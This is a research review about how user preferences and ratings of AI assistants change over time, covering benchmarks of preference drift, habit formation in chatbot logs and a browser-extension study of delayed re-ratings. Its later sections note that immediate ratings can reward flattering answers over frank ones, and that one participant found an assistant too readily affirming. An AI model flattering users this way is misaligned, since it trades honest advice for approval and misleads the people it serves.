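Even the real changes in these ratings could be changes in belief rather than taste, because new experiences teach people what they like. Someone who rates camping 6 before their first trip and 2 after it may have had the same taste all along and wrongly predicted how much they would enjoy it, much as Alice couldn't know how she felt about Uber until she took one.

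At each survey in the study, people also predicted how they would rate their preferences at later ones. These forecasts could help separate changes in taste from changes in belief, because people who correctly predicted a drift in their ratings were probably expecting their tastes to change. Li and colleagues note that the forecasts could also test for projection bias, the tendency to expect future tastes to resemble present ones more than they will, but they don't report the result of such a test.

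### Assistants that keep serving the old preference

Li and colleagues used these figures to build simulated users whose preferences change about as often, and then tested whether AI models adjust to the changes. In one example, a user likes philosophical discussion in the Socratic style, full of questions. She becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks, but never says so. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the model has to pick from five options the reply that suits her. One of the wrong options is in the old Socratic style.

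The test has 4,245 such questions, about 59% of them on preferences that had changed. Each comes with about six months of conversation, roughly as much text as a 400-page book. The best of the 25 models in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. On average, the models got 25.1% right when the preference had changed and 27.9% when it hadn't. They picked the outdated preference in 29.2% of their mistakes, compared with the 25% expected if mistakes had been spread evenly across the four wrong options.

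Both effects are small, and the second varies with which of three AI models wrote the conversations and questions. When OpenAI's o3 wrote them, 38.2% of wrong answers matched the outdated preference. For the other two writers, the figures were 25.7% and 24.6%, about what evenly spread mistakes would give. The scores may also be low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the full history.

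A smaller experiment with two newer models gives clearer evidence. It used 200 questions on changed preferences and varied how much the model saw.

| What the model saw | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: chose old preference | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: chose old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
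| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

With the full history, the old preference accounted for about 41% of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes and 53% of Gemini's. Cutting the history down to the relevant conversations didn't help, which suggests the models' main problem was working out what the promotion implied, rather than finding the passage that mentioned it. Asking them to take notes first and record any preference that had changed lowered their scores, to 21.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 42.0% for Gemini.

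The intended answers were reasonable. Li and colleagues gave three annotators the user's earlier preference and what the user had said about the event. In 52 of 60 cases, at least two of them picked the new preference the simulation had assigned.

Real users are less predictable, though. In the human study, more than four in five events were not followed by a large shift of the kind Li and colleagues were counting. An assistant that hears about a promotion would therefore do better to ask before dropping its user's favorite style, since dropping it would often be a mistake. The executive's new preference may not even reflect a change of taste. Stigler and Becker would say that her time had become more expensive.

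### Preferences that depend on the situation

A preference can vary from day to day and still be stable. *Beyond Static Profiles* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stable preferences, which hold in every context, from situational ones, which depend on the context. These terms are a little misleading, because a situational preference can last for decades. Someone may always want short answers at work and long ones at home. If they take August off, their log will shift toward long answers and then back, even though what they want hasn't changed.

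*CUPID* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) describes a researcher who wants an assistant to stress classical methods in papers written with Dr. Chen and computational methods in papers written with Dr. Park. Its 756 simulated histories include users like this one and users who reversed a preference within a single context. An assistant can tell the two kinds of user apart only by comparing requests made in the same context. A request for computational methods shows a change in preference if the paper is with Dr. Chen, but not if it is with Dr. Park.

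Less than half of what each of ten models inferred about the user's preference in this case was correct. None of the models was newer than early 2025. The remedy suggested earlier, comparing ratings within one kind of task, isn't enough here because both papers are the same kind of task. The log would also have to record who the co-author was.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) attributes 74% of people's behavior to the situation and 26% to lasting differences between people. Li and colleagues cite the study as evidence that passing states can matter more than stable traits. However, the numbers, which come from a dataset called Chameleon, are much weaker evidence than they look.

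Chameleon consists of 5,001 Reddit posts from 2006 to 2016, with three posts from each of 1,667 people, who wrote each of their three in a different community. It contains no conversations with an AI and no ratings of answers. Harry and colleagues extracted features from each post and had GPT-4o fill in personality, values, motivation and risk questionnaires as if it were the post's author, without asking the real authors anything. They then calculated how much of the variation in the scores was between people and how much was between posts by the same person.

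This method counts any error in the scores as variation in the person's state, and the error seems to be large. Harry and colleagues extracted the features with both word lists and a language model. For the same trait in the same posts, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of only 0.06. They report much higher agreement between whole profiles, 0.71, but that may mostly be because some scales run higher than others for nearly everybody.

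Harry and colleagues estimate that lasting differences between people account for 25% to 31% of the variation in scores across the 26 scales. They acknowledge that having only three posts per person inflates this share. If their calculation doesn't correct for this, random scores would have given nearly the same result. The average of three random scores has a third of the variance of a single score, so a calculation that treated all the variation in people's averages as lasting differences would put the lasting share at (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25%.

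They argue against noise partly because the split is similar across scales, but noise would produce that similarity too. Their better argument is that the scores differ between communities in sensible ways. For example, posts in a forum about suicide score higher on neuroticism, and posts about personal finance score higher on concern for security. So the scores contain some information about the situation. But these differences don't show that the situation accounts for three quarters of the variation, and they have little bearing on whether someone who likes long answers in January will like them in April.

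A separate experiment in the same paper is more relevant to training. Harry and colleagues gave three preference models the same answers with descriptions of different users. When the user was described as anxious and distressed, one model scored the answers higher than it did with no description, and the other two scored them lower. Those scores can't all reflect what a distressed person wants, so giving a preference model information about a user's state doesn't ensure that it will use the information well.

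### Habits that form within five sessions

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) gives a reason for caution about concluding that users like what they keep doing for months. The researchers studied 139,535 chat sessions from April 2023 to May 2024 by 7,955 users of WildChat, the free chatbot service whose public logs Liu and colleagues also used. In each session's opening message, the researchers separated what the user wanted done from the words around the request, such as "please" or "can you help me."

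Users kept bringing new tasks but soon stopped trying new wording. According to formulas that Zhu and colleagues fitted to data from regular users, someone with 20 sessions had tried about 14 kinds of task but only three or four kinds of wording. Most of the variety in wording appeared within the first three to five sessions. People who wrote "please" in one of their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Users settled on different wording, and their wording did not become more alike with practice.

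These are habits in how users ask, and the logs contain no ratings, so the study can't show whether users' opinions of answers settle as fast. Like these habits, any steady behavior in a log, including a user's consistent choice of long answers, could reflect taste, learning or inertia.

The simplest explanation is taste, since polite people say "please" in their first session and in their fiftieth. Zhu and colleagues tried to allow for this with a statistical model that gives each user a personal tendency to use a word, and they still found a strong link between early and later use. But whether someone used a word in their first five sessions is a fixed fact about that user, so the model can't cleanly separate an early habit from a lifelong one, and Zhu and colleagues make no causal claim.

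Learning would also produce early variety followed by repetition, as it did among detergent buyers. A user tries a few ways of asking, finds one that works, and keeps using it. But users may have little to learn from. The chatbot gives a passable answer to almost any wording, so they seldom find out that another wording would have got them a better one. Zhu and colleagues prefer to think of users as forming habits, and they question the common view that users keep learning.

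Inertia means repeating a choice because changing it takes effort. Someone might keep opening long answers because they did so yesterday, without liking them more than short ones or thinking them more accurate.

One result favors the view that users learn over the view that they only repeat habits. When GPT-4 became available alongside GPT-3.5, 246 people used both, and their wording became more varied after they switched. A user who is learning should experiment again with a new product, whereas one acting only from habit would carry on as before. However, Zhu and colleagues compared the variety within a user's last few GPT-3.5 sessions to the difference between those sessions and the first few with GPT-4. If wording drifts slowly, the second measure would be larger even without a switch, because it compares sessions further apart in time. The users also chose to switch, perhaps because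 they had new tasks in mind.

A company could separate the explanations better by randomly giving some new users short answers and others long ones for their first five sessions, then letting everyone choose. If both groups chose the same mix of short and long answers, early exposure wouldn't matter and their choices would probably reflect tastes they already had. If each group stuck with what it had been given, the company could make everyone choose again, with no default. If the gap then disappeared, that would suggest inertia. If it remained, the company could show both groups how accurate each format is, which should narrow the gap if the groups had learned different things. Any remaining difference might be an acquired taste.

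Zhu and colleagues' data also complicate the advice to give more weight to experienced users. People who went on to use the chatbot for longer had varied their wording more from the start. The experienced users in a log therefore differ from those who left in other ways besides experience, and their ratings may not show what the others would have thought if they had stayed.

### Asking again two days later

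Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried to get people to reassess chatbot answers they had actually used. They built a browser extension called BITE, which detects when someone talks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine subjects, such as travel, shopping or homework, and asks for ratings of the answer on a five-point scale. If the person later opens an email on the same subject that uses similar vocabulary, BITE shows them the original exchange and asks whether they would now rate it differently. For example, someone who opens a booking confirmation might be asked to reassess earlier travel advice.

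Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both a first and a second set of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Many ratings changed:

| Quality | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
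| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Ratings became less favorable in every row of the table. Only the change in trust was statistically significant, and only barely. With five tests, a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.01, which none of them reached. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, but that result wasn't significant, which suggests that the changes came from just a few people. With eight participants, one or two critical people could account for much of the overall decline. About 69% of the conversations BITE captured concerned homework, so the study provides little evidence about advice on health, money or relationships.

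The design has no comparison group that rated answers a second time without a prompt to reconsider, so we don't know how many ratings would have fallen anyway. A first rating of 5 can only stay the same or go down. Rating answers every day may also make people more critical. One participant said the repeated surveys made them notice how readily the assistant affirmed them, and they decided not to take its praise too seriously.

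The email is also not evidence that the answer had any consequences. Gebreegziabher and colleagues make clear that it is only an occasion to ask again. Their explanation of why people changed their minds comes from interviews. They did not record a reason with each rating, so we can't tell how many of the 32 drops in trust came after people checked the facts.

The interviews still show what such a check looks like. One participant had asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy and, completely sure of the answer, emailed it to colleagues. A colleague replied that the employer had repealed the policy. The participant confirmed this elsewhere and lowered their opinion of the answer. Another participant followed a recipe, had to turn to YouTube for the confusing parts, and ended up with less food than expected, though BITE had not collected a rating for that conversation. A third read several papers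 on the subject of a school project and then raised their ratings of the answer's relevance and accuracy.

### Facts, consequences and the passage of time

The workplace case is a very clear example of a changed belief. The participant wanted to state the current policy both before and after the colleague's reply. A change of taste could explain the lower rating only if they had stopped caring about accuracy just as they learned that the answer was inaccurate.

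A rating that changes after someone lives through the consequences of an answer is harder to interpret than one that changes after they check a fact, because experience can change tastes as well as beliefs. For example, someone who follows a recommendation to try oysters and gets food poisoning learns that the restaurant was a bad choice, and may also never want an oyster again. If they lower their rating, either change or both could be the reason. An information experiment avoids this problem by giving people the fact without the experience.

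Consequences also involve luck. If a restaurant has an 80% chance of pleasing a given user, recommending it is sensible, but one user in five will have a bad evening and may blame the assistant. Luck averages out over many users, but hindsight bias doesn't. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, so they may judge reasonable advice too harshly. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out in their results.

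Despite these problems, ratings given after the outcome would correct a serious fault of immediate ratings, which can reward flattery over frankness. In the earlier example of advice about cutting off a friend, only the flattering answer earned an immediate thumbs-up. If users waited until they knew whether the advice had been good, 80% of the frank answers and 40% of the flattering ones would earn a thumbs-up, so training on those ratings would favor frankness.

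Many users never find out that an answer was bad, unlike those who came back to tell Claude that they regretted sending a message it had drafted. A company that only waited for users to revise their ratings would hear mostly about mistakes that are easy to discover, such as code that doesn't run. It could also check a random sample of answers itself and tell the users what it found before asking them to rate again.

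Having a user rate the same answer again later doesn't alone show why the rating changed. Suppose a user rates an answer 9 on Monday and 7 on Wednesday. If it was a short answer, worth 10 when right and 0 when wrong, the user may have gone from 90% to 70% sure of it. If it was a long answer that they know to be right, the burden of reading it may now take 3 points off the rating instead of 1. Both cases leave the same record of two ratings and two dates. The user may also have forgotten what they liked about the answer, seen a better one on Tuesday and raised their standard, or been in a worse mood.

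A longer gap between ratings doesn't help separate changes in taste from changes in belief. Tastes probably change more over a year than over two days, but users also learn more in a year. The human study behind *HorizonBench* covers 13 weeks and records events as well as dates, but either kind of change could still explain how its ratings changed.

To distinguish the effect of time from the effect of new information, a company would have to vary them separately. In a hypothetical example, users at first give an average rating of 8 to a set of answers that later prove wrong. Two days later, the company asks one random group to rate the answers again, and the average is 7. It asks another random group at the same time, but first tells them that the answers were wrong, and the average is 3. Learning this accounts for the 4-point difference, because both groups waited equally long.

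The 1-point drop in the group that heard nothing is harder to explain. Some of those users may have checked the answers themselves, so the company should ask everyone, both times, how likely they think the answer is to be right. If only users who became less sure gave lower ratings, belief is the likely cause. If ratings also fell among users who are just as sure as before, the company can use the earlier check for changed standards and have them choose between the same pair of answers on both days. A user who is equally sure of both answers and now prefers the other one is more likely to have changed taste, provided they make the same choice again a week later.
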